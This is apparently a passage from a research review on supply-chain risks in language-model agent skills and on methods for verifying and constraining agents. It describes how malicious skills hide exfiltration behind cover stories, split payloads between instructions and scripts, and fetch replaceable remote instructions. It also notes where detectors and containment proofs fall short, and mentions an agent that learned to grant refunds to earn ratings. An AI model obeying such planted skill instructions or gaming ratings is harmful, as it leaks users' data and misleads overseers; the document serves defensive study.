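To find vulnerable skills, Liu, Wang and colleagues checked 31,132 skills from two marketplaces for 14 risky patterns, using a rule-based scanner and language models, and flagged 26.1%. Nearly half of the flagged skills, 12.8% of all skills, had only minor problems, such as relying on outside software without specifying an exact version. Another 8.1% of all skills had ambiguous patterns, and 5.2% had serious ones that might indicate malice, such as deliberately unreadable code. Intent was hard to establish even in the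 serious cases. The researchers read the 87 skills that looked most dangerous and found clear signs of malice in 23.

They tested their method on 200 skills that two experts had labelled by hand. It found 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 8 others. Half of those 8 were security tools, which have to inspect passwords and sensitive files to do their job.

Liu, Chen and colleagues scanned 98,380 skills to find malicious ones. They ran 4,287 suspicious skills in sealed test machines with fake passwords to see whether anything tried to steal them. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the 98,380 scanned. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

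The 0.16% figure is a lower bound, and may be far below the true rate, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers later reread 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired in that time. A trigger doesn't prove malice, but if every such candidate were malicious, the rate would be about 4%.

In a study by the security company Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, *Technical Report*) scanned 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub, and found a critical issue in 13.4%. They confirmed by manual review that 76 were malicious, but didn't have time to review everything the scanner flagged. Snyk offers a scanner for skills, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. The researchers report that their detectors caught at least 90% of the confirmed malicious skills, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because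 they found those skills by reviewing what the detectors flagged.

### Why the audits disagree

| Audit | Skills collected | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | December 2025 | Any of 14 risky patterns | 26.1% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | December 2025 | A high-severity pattern | 5.2% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February 2026 | A critical issue, according to a scanner | 13.4% |
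| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February 2026 | Malice, confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | January 2026 | Malice, confirmed by running the skill | 0.16% |

The audits' results differ mostly because each audit counted different things. Scanners can also give very different results for the same skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the marketplace Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 31% of the skills, but all five flagged only 33, or 0.12% of the total. Nearly three quarters of the flagged skills had a warning from just one scanner.

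Differences between marketplaces in the share of skills flagged also depend partly on the scanner. The scanners that ClawHub uses flagged 36% and 42% of its skills, while those on Skills.sh flagged between 4% and 14%. When Holzbauer and colleagues ran the same Cisco scanner on both marketplaces, it flagged 17% of skills on ClawHub and 14% on Skills.sh. The gap was larger with a scanner based on GPT-5.3, which flagged 39% on ClawHub and 27% on Skills.sh.

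Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many warnings were false because scanners ignore the project a skill belongs to. A skill that handles passwords looks less alarming inside a well-documented password manager. They examined 2,887 skill-project pairs in which two scanners had flagged the skill, and judged only 15 projects suspicious. Their figure of 0.52% is therefore a share of flagged cases, not of all skills. Two reviewers read 18 of the flagged projects and considered all of them harmless. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could evade this method by writing a convincing project around a harmful skill.

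A few prolific attackers can also change the totals quickly. One publisher accounted for 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703 malicious skills that Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected from public sources in *MalSkillBench*. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco figure of more than 800 malicious skills planted on ClawHub, roughly a fifth of the registry. An audit's result can therefore depend on whether it came before or after a bulk upload or clean-up, and on whether it counted near-identical copies separately.

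Together, the audits suggest that risky practices are common and confirmed malicious skills are much rarer. Their percentages are not the chance that a particular user will install a malicious skill, which depends on what that user downloads. A skill's popularity offers limited reassurance, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate download counts.

### What the user approves

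Liu, Wang and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what a user approves and what a skill does. Users often accept a whole skill without reviewing what it can do. In a December 2025 demonstration, security researchers built a skill that supposedly made animated images but also installed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Malicious skills often do things that their descriptions don't disclose. Of the 157 that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, 115 had functions that a reader could not have inferred from the public description, most often a connection to an undisclosed server. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes 131 confirmed malicious skills, of which 82 combined a harmless cover story with a hidden purpose. A cover story can be true but incomplete. If the clinic installed a skill for referral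 letters, the skill could write excellent letters while also sending copies to the skill's author.

Reading the code would not always reveal the problem, because a skill can direct the agent in ordinary language. A conventional scanner looks for dangerous operations in a program, so it can miss a written instruction to include a private file's contents in a summary, especially since the agent already has permission to read the file. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that 84.2% of the weaknesses in their malicious skills were in the main instruction file and only 8.5% in separate code. An instruction file can also contain commands for the agent to run, so some of that 84.2% may not have been purely verbal. Attempts to manipulate the agent through language made up about a third of the total.

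To measure how much the detectors miss, Guo and colleagues generated 3,214 malicious skills, keeping each one only if a real coding agent carried out the harmful act in a sealed environment. They then tested 12 detection tools on these skills, the 703 from public sources and 4,000 harmless ones. The best tool designed for skills caught 98.4% of attacks written in code but did badly on attacks written in natural language. Some general tools flagged too many harmless skills, including one that flagged 3,979 of the 4,000.

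Some skills split a harmful task between their instructions and a script, so that neither looks fully malicious alone, just as two safe skills can be harmful together. Guo and colleagues found that simply combining a code scanner with a detector for malicious instructions did not solve this, because neither tool examines how the instructions and script work together.

Malicious instructions have a disadvantage for an attacker because they work only if the model follows them. In the same study, 94.5% of the generated attacks that used code worked when tested, compared with 75.8% of those that used natural-language instructions. A more cautious model could lower the success rate of malicious instructions, but it offers less protection against a script that it never reads.

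The choice of test cases can also make a detector look much better than it is. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, ranked near the bottom on the full benchmark but at the top on the 703 skills from public sources, most of which came from one campaign to steal cryptocurrency. The share of malicious skills it caught differed by 66 percentage points depending on the test set.

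### Skills that change after approval

Even if the clinic's administrator reads every line of a skill and finds nothing wrong, the skill may behave differently next month. The simplest reason is that it has been updated. Skills are updated often, sometimes automatically, and approval of one version does not cover the next.

A skill's behavior can also change while its files stay the same. Some skills tell the agent to fetch more instructions or code from an outside address each time the skill is used. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found outside dependencies that nobody could verify in 2.9% of ClawHub skills and in 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. A reviewer sees only the content at that address on the day of the review, and whoever controls the address can replace the content later.

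The skill for Moltbook told agents to check regularly for a new version and download it, so the site's operator could have sent new instructions to the agents of 1.5 million users. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present this as a risk, not as an attack that took place. Developers use the same mechanism because it also delivers legitimate improvements.

Ordinary software dependencies create a milder version of the problem. In a labelled sample of 1,218 skills, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the most common weakness was relying on other software without specifying its version, which 156 skills did. When that software's developer releases an update, the skill runs the new code even though the skill's author has changed nothing.

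A skill's author can change too. Some marketplaces link to projects on GitHub instead of storing the skills. If a project's owner changes their account name, a stranger may be able to register the old name and publish something else at the address the marketplace still lists. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills open to this kind of takeover, all belonging to seven abandoned projects. The most popular had 2,032 recorded downloads, though the median among those with download figures was 25. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent attacks and told the marketplaces.

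Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that marketplaces distribute fixed copies of skills, as ClawHub already does by hosting them itself. If the clinic kept the copy its administrator had read, a new owner or an unannounced edit could not change it. A fixed copy would not help if the skill fetched its instructions from elsewhere, or if the assistant could rewrite the skill from experience. Mao and colleagues found that mixing harmless tasks into the same update did not remove an unsafe step, and that agents kept it alongside genuine improvements.

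## When can an extended agent be re-verified without starting again?

Adding an action voids a proof about the old set of actions, but an engineer may not have to repeat all the work. Re-verification means showing that a property still holds after a change. How much of the earlier proof the engineer can reuse depends on the kind of change. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon 2011, first published in 2000) works this out in detail for agents that revise their own plans. A model checker verifies each plan before the agent goes into service and again after every revision. If a check fails, the agent tries a different revision or repairs the plan. The repeat checks happen while the agent is working, so Gordon wanted them to be fast.

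### What a model checker does

Gordon's plans are finite-state machines. Such a machine has a fixed list of states, a set of actions allowed in each state, and a next state for each action. Here is an invented one for the clinic's assistant, which starts in the first state:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Wait | Waiting |
| Waiting | Open a record | Record open |
| Record open | Close the record | Waiting |
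| Record open | Write a draft | Draft ready |
| Draft ready | Close the record | Waiting |

The clinic wants two properties:

$$\Box\,\neg\,\text{send-outside}\qquad\qquad \Box\,(\text{open}\rightarrow\Diamond\,\text{close})$$

The first is an invariance property, which requires that a forbidden action never happen. The second is a response property. The diamond means "eventually", so every opening of a record must be followed at some point by a closing.

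To check the first property, the program begins in the starting state and follows every transition, marking each state to avoid exploring it twice. If it finds the forbidden action, it reports an error. The search must end because the machine has finitely many states.

To check the second property, the checker searches for loops. A finite machine can run for ever only by repeating states, so a record could stay open for ever only if the assistant could open it and then enter a loop that never closes it. The checker builds a second machine that accepts exactly the runs that break the property, runs the two machines in step, and looks for such a loop in the combination. If it finds one, it prints the run as a counterexample. In the table, the only loop without a closing is waiting, and the assistant can't return to waiting after opening a record until it has closed it, so the second property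 holds too.

The work grows quickly when several agents must be checked together, because their state counts multiply. Three machines with 45 states each have 91,125 joint states.

### Changes that need no new check

If the clinic deletes the third row, the assistant must always write a draft after opening a record. This change only removes runs, so both properties still hold and don't need to be checked again. Gordon proves that deleting a transition, or allowing fewer actions on it, preserves any property expressible in temporal logic, the notation used above.

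This holds even though disabling a function can prevent something good from happening, because Gordon's definition counts only endless runs. If the clinic deleted both closing rows, the assistant could open a record, write a draft and get stuck. That run ends, so it doesn't count as a violation, and the response property still holds under this definition. Gordon says the agent should also check that its plan isn't useless, meaning that at least one endless run remains. But this plan would pass, because the assistant can still wait for ever.

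Redirecting an action is safe for only some properties. Suppose writing a draft now leads back to "Record open", so that the assistant can write a second draft. No new action has become possible, so the ban on sending records outside still holds. But the assistant could now write drafts forever without closing the record. Gordon proves that redirecting an action preserves every invariance property if the action now leads back to the state where it was taken, or to a state the agent could already reach from there in one step. She finds no such guarantee for response properties.

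When several agents each follow their own plan, redirection loses even the first guarantee, and only deleting and narrowing remain safe. In Gordon's example, one rover collects samples, a second carries them to a lander, and the lander transmits data to Earth. The second rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting. Suppose the lander revises its plan to stay in its transmitting state at a point where it used to switch to receiving. The lander has gained no new action, but the second rover can now reach its delivering state, where it can only deliver, while the lander is still free to transmit.

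### Checking only the part that changed

Adding an action requires a check, but sometimes a very small one. Suppose the clinic lets the assistant e-mail a finished draft to the patient and then go back to waiting. This adds a transition to the machine from "Draft ready" to "Waiting", two states that another transition already connects.

For the invariance property, Gordon's method only has to test whether the new action is forbidden. E-mailing the patient is not forbidden, so the property still holds. If the earlier check had shown that the assistant could never reach "Draft ready", even this test would be unnecessary. The test misses no violations and raises no false alarms.

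For the response property, the method compares the new action with the old one on the same transition. The old action, closing the record, is the required response and the new action is not, so the method rejects the change. The rejection is correct here, because the assistant could open a record, write a draft, e-mail it and then wait forever with the record open. But the method doesn't check what happens after that transition. It would still reject the change if the assistant always closed any open record as soon as it began waiting, even though the change would then be harmless.

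Gordon tested this on randomly generated machines. With three machines of 45 states each, the quick response test took about six millionths of a second and a full check took 48 minutes on average, making the quick test roughly half a billion times faster. However, half of the quick test's verdicts on these machines were false alarms, as were a third on machines with 25 states. Gordon argues that the false alarms matter little, since an agent can try a long series of revisions in less time than one full check takes.

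The comparison also overstates the quick test's speed advantage. The full check was slow largely because it listed every violation, 12,553 per run on average, and started a further search for each. In another of Gordon's experiments, the machines were the same size but the changes caused no violations, and a full check of response properties took 0.77 seconds.

A change that connects two previously unconnected states is harder to deal with, because it may let the agent reach parts of the machine it could not reach before. Gordon's method for such changes restarts the search at the altered state instead of the beginning. When her random changes caused no violations, the method was more than 200 times as fast as a full check on invariance properties and about eight times as fast on response properties. When there were many violations to list, it saved only about 16% of the time on response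 properties, and that difference was not statistically significant. In the worst case, it searches as much as a full check does.

### Is a wholly new action covered?

Gordon's formal results cover changes to an agent's transitions when its vocabulary of actions is fixed. She sets aside changes to the vocabulary, although in one of her examples an agent discovers a new action, "d", and adds it to an existing transition. Allowing another action in a state may require changes to several transitions at once. Her table of recommended methods omits this operation because she didn't know whether a series of small checks would be faster than one full check.

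A wholly new action also requires somebody to decide whether it belongs on the forbidden list, which no checker can do. The quick invariance test only checks whether the action is on the list. The example above treated "e-mail the patient" and "send outside" as different actions, but a real e-mail function is a single function with a field for the address. If an engineer added it to the machine as "send" and left the list unchanged, the test would approve it, because the list contains "send-outside" and not "send". The engineer has to rewrite the property to cover the new action before any check, quick or full, is useful.

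Gordon's approach doesn't handle time limits, so it could not check that an agent reports every urgent result within an hour. It also doesn't handle plans in which actions have probabilities.

### Updating what an agent can reach

A similar shortcut exists for combined abilities, where the question is whether the closure, everything an agent can reach by combining its abilities, contains something forbidden. Spera shows how to update the closure when somebody adds a rule $S\to T$. Let $A$ be the agent's starting abilities and $C$ the old closure. The new closure is

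$$\text{cl}'(A)=\begin{cases}\text{cl}(A\cup T) & \text{if } S\subseteq C\\ C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The program first looks up whether the agent can already reach every condition of the new rule. If the agent can't, the rule changes nothing for now and the old result still holds.

Suppose that, before the clinic installed e-mail, an engineer realised that calendar invitations could give away why a patient was coming in, and wrote the rule

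$$\{\text{book},\ \text{e-mail}\}\to\{\text{reveal reason for visit}\}$$

The assistant had no e-mail, so its closure stayed the same. But the engineer had to keep a record of the rule, because it would matter as soon as the assistant gained e-mail.

Installing e-mail adds a starting ability instead of a rule, so the formula doesn't apply directly. The program can still continue from the old closure by adding e-mail and checking the rules that list it as a condition, then any rules that depend on their results. Here it finds two, the new rule and the older one under which reading and e-mailing together allow disclosure. Both now apply, and the agent fails the check. The program doesn't have to recheck rules that involve only drafting or booking.

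Deleting a rule can only shrink the closure, so an agent that was safe remains safe, as with Gordon's deletions. Working out the smaller closure takes a fresh calculation, because the agent might still reach the same ability in another way. But computing a closure is fast even from scratch, so the shortcut is mainly useful for systems with very many rules or frequent changes.

### Agents that update their descriptions of actions

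A proof about a plan also depends on accurate descriptions of what each action does. Some researchers try to keep these descriptions up to date in belief-desire-intention agents, whose programs explicitly set out the agent's beliefs, goals and plans. A model checker can analyse such a program directly.

Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, proposed a cycle in which the agent notices that an action no longer works, learns a new description of the action, patches the affected plans and verifies them again. They suggested that full re-verification might be unnecessary if a newly learned action achieved some or all of what the old one did, but left the exact conditions for later work.

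The group then built most of this cycle into a system, which Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues describe in *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*. Each action in the system has preconditions and expected effects. For example, a patrolling robot's action "move from 0 to 1" requires the robot to be at point 0 and should leave it at point 1. The robot logs the outcome each time it performs an action. Once an action has failed a set number of times within the recent log, the system scores the outcomes of those failures, giving newer ones more weight, and adopts the highest-scoring outcome as the action's new description.

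Suppose an obstacle keeps diverting the robot to point 3. The system now describes "move from 0 to 1" as an action that leads from 0 to 3. A planning program then finds a sequence that achieves the original effect, which is to carry out that action and then move from 3 to 1. This sequence replaces the old action throughout the robot's plans.

Stringer and colleagues tested the system on a map of five points, with ten runs for each setting. When each optional route had a 10% chance of being available, the system found a patch in three of the ten runs. When the chance was 50% or more, it found a patch in at least nine.

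The system does not verify the patched plans. The patched robot visits point 3 earlier in its round, which might break a rule against entering point 3 before inspecting point 2. Stringer and colleagues left this verification for future work because their model checker runs "very slowly", though a robot with idle periods could run the checks then. They also considered verifying the original plan in advance against every possible replacement sequence up to some length. That would produce an unwieldy number of states, and programmers would have to write fail-safe plans for events that could never happen.

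The new descriptions also depend on what the agent notices. The system assumes that its perceptions are accurate, and it revises a description only after a failure. If a calendar began e-mailing invitations, the agent would not notice, because each booking would still succeed. The description of "book" would stay the same, and plans that used it would still pass model checking. In their earlier paper, Stringer and colleagues did not assume that the agent's model of itself was complete. They also warned that where learning from failure is dangerous, as with drones, a controlled stop may be safer than trying to recover.

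### Proving that a skill stays within its declared capabilities

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies verification to the skills that users install in language-model agents. Metere is a consultant, and the paper describes methods built into the author's own software, enclawed. Each skill carries a manifest, a file that declares which capabilities it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network. The aim is to prove containment:

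$$\text{caps}(\tau)\subseteq D$$

Here $D$ is the declared set, $\tau$ is the record of everything that happens in a session, and $\text{caps}(\tau)$ is the set of capabilities that appear in $\tau$.

An analyst can study a skill's scripts as ordinary programs, but cannot predict what a language model will do after reading the skill's instructions. Metere therefore makes no attempt to predict it. The proof treats the model as an opponent that might request any action at any time, and relies on three layers of checks around it:

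| Layer | What it is meant to show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the scripts | No script can have an effect outside the declared set | Actions the model requests itself |
| A gate in front of the tools | No request outside the declared set reaches a tool | What a script does once it is running |
| A search through possible sessions | Nothing changes without an approved entry in the log | Sessions longer than a set limit, typically about 100 requests |

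The first layer examines scripts without running them. It replaces exact values with summaries, such as "any file in this folder", and works out every effect the script might have. The resulting list may include effects that never occur, but it should not omit any that could. If a script builds and runs new code, the analysis treats that code as capable of any effect.

The second layer uses refinement types, which attach a condition to a kind of data, so the function that passes requests to tools accepts only requests whose capability is in the manifest. For the third layer, a program called a solver looks for a sequence of requests that would change something without an approved log entry. Software that runs alongside the agent checks for such changes during longer sessions.

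Metere's worked example is a skill that downloads a web page and summarises it. The manifest declares two capabilities, but the script analysis finds a third, writing to a cache folder. The operator can then declare the cache write or rewrite the script. This is useful because scripts often change while their descriptions stay the same.

The skill comes with a file of verification results. Each time the host software loads the skill, it repeats the checks and compares the outcome with the file. If somebody has changed the script's effects since the proof, the skill loses its verified status. Metere reports that the slowest layer takes a few seconds per skill. For a small script, then, starting again may be quick enough that nobody needs shortcuts like Gordon's.

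The proof has a gap, however. Metere's definition of containment covers every capability in the record, including those in requests that the gate refused, but none of the layers prevents a model from requesting something forbidden. The layers can establish that no undeclared action is carried out, which is the more important claim.

The published software is also weaker than the methods in the paper. It searches scripts for known text patterns instead of using a full analyser, so it could miss a way of writing files that nobody had listed. It also replaces the solver with a program that tries every possible sequence of requests. With three declared capabilities and one symbol for everything else, there are $4^{100}$ (about $10^{60}$) sequences of 100 requests, which is too many to try. Metere estimates that this search is practical for up to ten capabilities and eight requests.

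### Containment is not good conduct

Suppose the clinic installs a skill for referral letters that declares two capabilities, reading records and sending e-mail. If the assistant then e-mails a patient's file to a stranger, the clinic has broken its rule, but the containment proof is still correct because the assistant used only the capabilities the skill declared.

Metere calculates that a model can leak at most $\log_2(|D|+1)$ bits with each request, where $|D|$ is the number of declared capabilities. For an assistant with four capabilities, that is about 2.3 bits. But this counts only which capability the model chose, not the content of the request, and the body of a single e-mail can contain an entire medical record.

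A skill that only reads records and a skill that only sends e-mail can together disclose a record while each keeps to its own manifest. So the method's requirement that each skill keep to its manifest doesn't eliminate leaks between skills, as Metere also says it does.

Containment is most valuable when the declared set is small and harmless. If a skill declares only that it reads one folder of letter templates, and the gate works, an attacker who takes complete control of the model through that skill still can't use it to e-mail a record. This is close to an inability argument for the skill, and it doesn't depend on the model behaving well. The model could still reveal something in an ordinary reply to the user, as Metere acknowledges, because a reply uses no declared capability.

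Once a skill has a powerful capability, safety depends on how the model uses it, and none of these methods proves that the model will use it safely. Gordon could check a revised plan because the plan lists the next state for every action. A language model has no such list, and a new skill gives it text that may be new to it. Metere mentions research that treats language models as machines with probabilistic outputs, which might let a checker calculate how likely a bad action is. That would require an accurate model of the probabilities, which the developers of closed models don't provide. If the clinic changes its referral-letter skill, it can repeat the checks on the scripts and the gate within seconds, but it has to run the assistant to find out whom the assistant will now write to.

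## Which designs keep new abilities within set limits?

Even after rechecking the scripts and gates, the clinic won't know how its language model will use e-mail. It can still limit any harm by changing the system around the model. It could put a checker between the model and its tools, withhold some permissions, have staff approve messages, or replace the general e-mail function with a few narrow ones.

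### Ethical governors

An ethical governor examines each proposed action before the agent carries it out. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, trace the idea to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which designed a governor for armed aircraft and tested it in simulation. When the aircraft proposes an attack, the governor takes four steps:

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
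2. It compares these statements with prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the mission's own rules. If the attack breaks any prohibition, the governor blocks it.
3. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
4. It searches for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to others. If no option is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

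In one simulated mission, the aircraft found enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery. The governor treated the cemetery as a protected cultural site, blocked the attack and reported the reason to the planning system.

The governor's verdict can be wrong if its information is wrong. Arkin's group assumed that the aircraft could reliably tell soldiers from civilians, and Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies supplied this information in advance. The fourth step also relied on hypothetical figures for each weapon, including the distance at which it would harm civilians. If engineers fitted a new weapon, somebody would have to add its figures. If the distance entered was too small, the governor could approve an attack that hit a hospital, even though its rules worked as designed.

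When nobody has described a new ability, the outcome depends on the governor's default. Let $S$ be the actions known to be safe and $H$ the actions known to be harmful. The two possible defaults are:

$$\text{Block unless known safe: allow } a \text{ only if } a\in S$$

$$\text{Allow unless known harmful: allow } a \text{ unless } a\in H$$

These policies agree on every action that somebody has correctly classified. They differ on unclassified actions, and every new ability starts out unclassified.

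Arkin's governor uses both defaults. It blocks a lethal action unless the action passes every test, but it allows all other actions without examining them. If the aircraft gained a radio jammer, it could cut off a hospital's radio contact with its ambulances without the governor examining the action.

Blocking by default is safer for the clinic's records, because the e-mail function would not work until somebody had described it. But the assistant also could not report an urgent laboratory result on a Friday evening. The administrator would then be under pressure to approve e-mail quickly, perhaps with a rule as broad as "sending e-mail is safe", which would remove the default's protection. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) recommends blocking by default and giving the software no switch for turning its checks off. That would stop an administrator from disabling the governor,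 but not from writing a rule that is too broad.

### Applying a rule to a particular action

Rules usually describe kinds of action, but an agent proposes particular actions. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that handles the two separately. A moral module uses written reasons and priorities to determine which kinds of action are permissible. The agent chooses a particular action, and a guard checks whether it belongs to a permitted kind.

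Their example is an AI therapist that is allowed to report a patient's risk of self-harm and proposes to call a telephone number. The guard might reject the call if the number does not belong to an emergency service, so it needs a way to look up whose number it is. At the clinic, a guard enforcing the rule "letters may go to the patient's doctor" would need a way to check which addresses belong to that doctor.

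The same example shows how people discover a missing rule. At first, the therapist's rules require it to protect private data. A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves, and the therapist does nothing because the patient's location is private. A human adviser then tells the system that it should have reported the risk, and the system adds a rule that outranks privacy. This correction is easy to inspect, but it comes too late to help the first patient.

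If the next patient asks the therapist not to intervene, the priorities do not determine whether to respect that wish or report the risk. The moral module permits both, so the agent makes the choice that the governor was meant to constrain. Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept implementations but have not yet evaluated the full design.

Training a governor to judge ordinary language could avoid the need to write rules for every new action. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, tried this for a simulated robot arm. They trained a small language model on descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, then converted its predictions into a risk score:

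$$R=0.6\,p+0.2\,\big(1-\max(p,1-p)\big)+0.2\,\text{Var}(p,1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that a task is unsafe. The second term is meant to add risk when the model is uncertain, and the third measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If the score reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task.

This governor can score any new task someone describes, but it was often wrong. It accepted 419 of 1,285 unacceptable descriptions, about a third, and rejected 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones. During training, its error on unfamiliar examples roughly tripled while its error on the training examples fell, which suggests that it was memorizing them. The formula is also flawed, because its third term is largest when the model is most certain and so partly cancels the second.

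Larger models would probably do better, but they also make mistakes when applying written rules. *DAR* (2026) tested language models on questions about US tax law, immigration decisions and airline baggage policies. Even leading models with tools were only partly accurate, and tools could make weaker models worse.

### Harms that add up and duties to act

Governors usually judge actions one at a time. In *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) argue that small violations can add up to serious harm. They propose a filter that scores how badly each action breaks a set of norms, changes the action as little as possible to reduce the score, and keeps a running total. Their results so far are only illustrative.

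The method suits actions that a filter can adjust gradually, such as turning a steering wheel, but it is unclear how a filter could slightly change an e-mail's recipient. The running total also misses harm that actions cause only in combination. Suppose the assistant sends a researcher ten messages, each with one fact about an unnamed patient, and the facts together identify the patient. If no single message breaks a norm, each scores zero and so does the total. The total would catch this harm only if each message's score took the earlier messages into account.

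Most governors also cannot make an agent do something it has not proposed. Dennis and Fisher note that several research groups recognized the need to suggest alternatives, but many of the systems they surveyed only veto or rank the options they receive. A later version of the consequence engine, for example, evaluated only a limited set of options from the robot's controller. If engineers added a loudspeaker without changing the controller, it might never propose shouting a warning.

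### Limited permissions and isolation

An administrator can also withhold an ability from some of the agent's sessions. The clinic could run one session that can read records but not send anything, and another that can send e-mail but not open records. As long as the sessions stay isolated from each other, the second cannot disclose a record, however the model behaves, because it never receives one.

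Some information has to cross the barrier because most of the clinic's letters are about patients' records. If the first session can pass free text to the second, it can pass a whole record. Limiting it to a patient number and an appointment's date and time prevents this, but the second session can then write only a reminder, not a referral letter. The barrier must also cover every way data can leave the building, including scripts.

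Metere proposes giving every tool input and output a confidentiality label. Anything made from several inputs takes the strictest of their labels. A letter based on a patient's record therefore becomes as confidential as the record, and the software can stop it from leaving. This protection works even when two skills share a session, because the label follows the information.

The labels can also block too much. A message that gives only an appointment time becomes confidential if the assistant got the time from a patient's record. So does a letter the patient has asked for. According to Metere, showing that a label can safely be lowered is an open problem.

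### Checking the whole set of skills

Skills in the same session combine their access, so a user needs to check the whole installed set. Wang and colleagues built a checker into SkillReact that checks the set whenever someone installs a skill. It looks for the ten forbidden combinations and takes less than a millisecond.

The main drawback is false alarms. A user who added an eleventh skill to ten others, all drawn at random from those that passed the individual check, would get about two warnings on average, and the audit suggests that most of them would be false. Blocking every flagged pair would rule out many useful combinations, but a user who only got warnings might soon learn to ignore them.

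The checker could also miss a dangerous pair of abilities that involves a new kind of ability. Its eight categories cover files, networks, credentials and other features of a computer, but not payments or a robot's movements, so no forbidden combination includes those.

Wang and colleagues recommend using isolation alongside install-time checks, though they did not measure how much isolation would help. The two methods work well together because the software could run a flagged pair of skills in separate sessions instead of refusing the pair. A false alarm would then inconvenience the user but leave both skills usable.

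### When a person has to approve an action

Metere's scheme requires human approval mainly for irreversible actions, meaning those that the software running the agent cannot undo by itself. That software can hold a file change in a buffer and discard it if something goes wrong, but it cannot recall an e-mail once the message has gone. How often it asks for approval depends on how thoroughly somebody has checked the skill:

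| Trust level | What somebody has checked | Irreversible actions on the skill's declared list | Other irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Ask a person | Ask a person |
| Declared | An authorized person has examined the skill and vouched for the list | Proceed and record | May ask a person |
| Tested | The skill has also passed trials with agents inclined to destructive actions | Proceed, and check regularly that the record matches what happened | May ask a person |
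| Formal | A program has also checked a proof that the skill keeps to its list | As for tested skills | May ask a person |

The paper's description of the last column is inconsistent about whether the software refuses every action missing from the list or may refer such an action to a person. Metere originally described the formal level as an aspiration and later supplied methods for reaching it, but the proof does not cover the language model itself.

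The levels are meant to reduce approval fatigue. If the software asks about every irreversible action, busy people may start to approve requests without reading them. This is plausible, but Metere did not measure it. In the scheme's main set of 27,000 simulated runs, an automatic component approved every irreversible action, so the results don't show how people behave.

Those runs tested whether the software could detect a mismatch between its record of approved actions and the actual changes. It found every planted fault and raised no false alarms, which is unsurprising because each fault was exactly this kind of mismatch. Metere acknowledges that the comparison misses harmful content sent to an approved destination and data that leaks through a channel the software does not record.

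A more serious weakness for the clinic is that once the administrator marks a skill for referral letters as declared, the assistant can send letters without asking anyone. Confirming that the skill needs e-mail does not show that the assistant will choose the right recipients. Reducing approvals would be much safer if the declared list allowed e-mail only to one hospital's referral office, which the scheme permits because an entry can name a destination.

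The scheme also bars agents from editing a skill during a session without approval, and it requires an edited skill to be verified again before the next session. This slows down agents that improve their own skills. The rules also do not cover ordinary notes, which can change how an agent uses a verified skill.

### Falling back to something simpler

Checks during operation can stop an action or trigger other responses. In Costantini's design, an agent that violates a constraint can take a corrective action, inspect its own internal state or replace one of its software components. The designer can set how often each check runs. This timing is crucial for irreversible actions, because a check that runs once a minute may discover a disclosure too late to prevent it.

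Costantini also suggests that an agent could sometimes refuse to act as its designers programmed it to, if doing so would conflict with ethical rules it has since learned. This could correct a designer's mistake. But agents can also learn bad lessons, as when a customer-service agent learned that granting refunds earned high ratings. Somebody would therefore have to check the learned rules too.

The Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simpler verified one. A decision module hands control to the simpler controller whenever the system approaches the limits of safe operation, as Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) explain in *GURU*. Engineers can improve the capable controller without verifying all of it, as long as the decision module switches in time and the simpler controller can recover.

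A new ability can break both conditions. Suppose engineers verified the fallback for an aircraft with a fixed weight and later let it drop cargo. Dropping cargo changes how the aircraft flies, so the old limits may be wrong. The cargo could also injure somebody on the ground even if the aircraft stayed within all its speed and height limits.

Language-model agents pose another problem because a single action can move them from a safe state to serious harm. An aircraft usually approaches a dangerous height gradually, which gives the decision module time to react. An assistant can disclose a record in one e-mail, so the module has to check each message before it is sent, as a governor does.

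The clinic at least has a good fallback. When a message fails a check, the assistant can save it as a draft for staff to sign, as it did before it had e-mail. The clinic could also hold every outgoing message for ten minutes so that staff could cancel it. That would make e-mail briefly reversible, but it would help only if a person or an automatic check looked at the messages in that time.

GURU applies a similar pattern to engineering work, such as simulating airflow around an aircraft. Learned components propose actions, a rules engine checks them against fixed limits, and established physics software makes the final decision. When a proposal breaks a rule, the engine can block it, use a fallback or refer it to a person.

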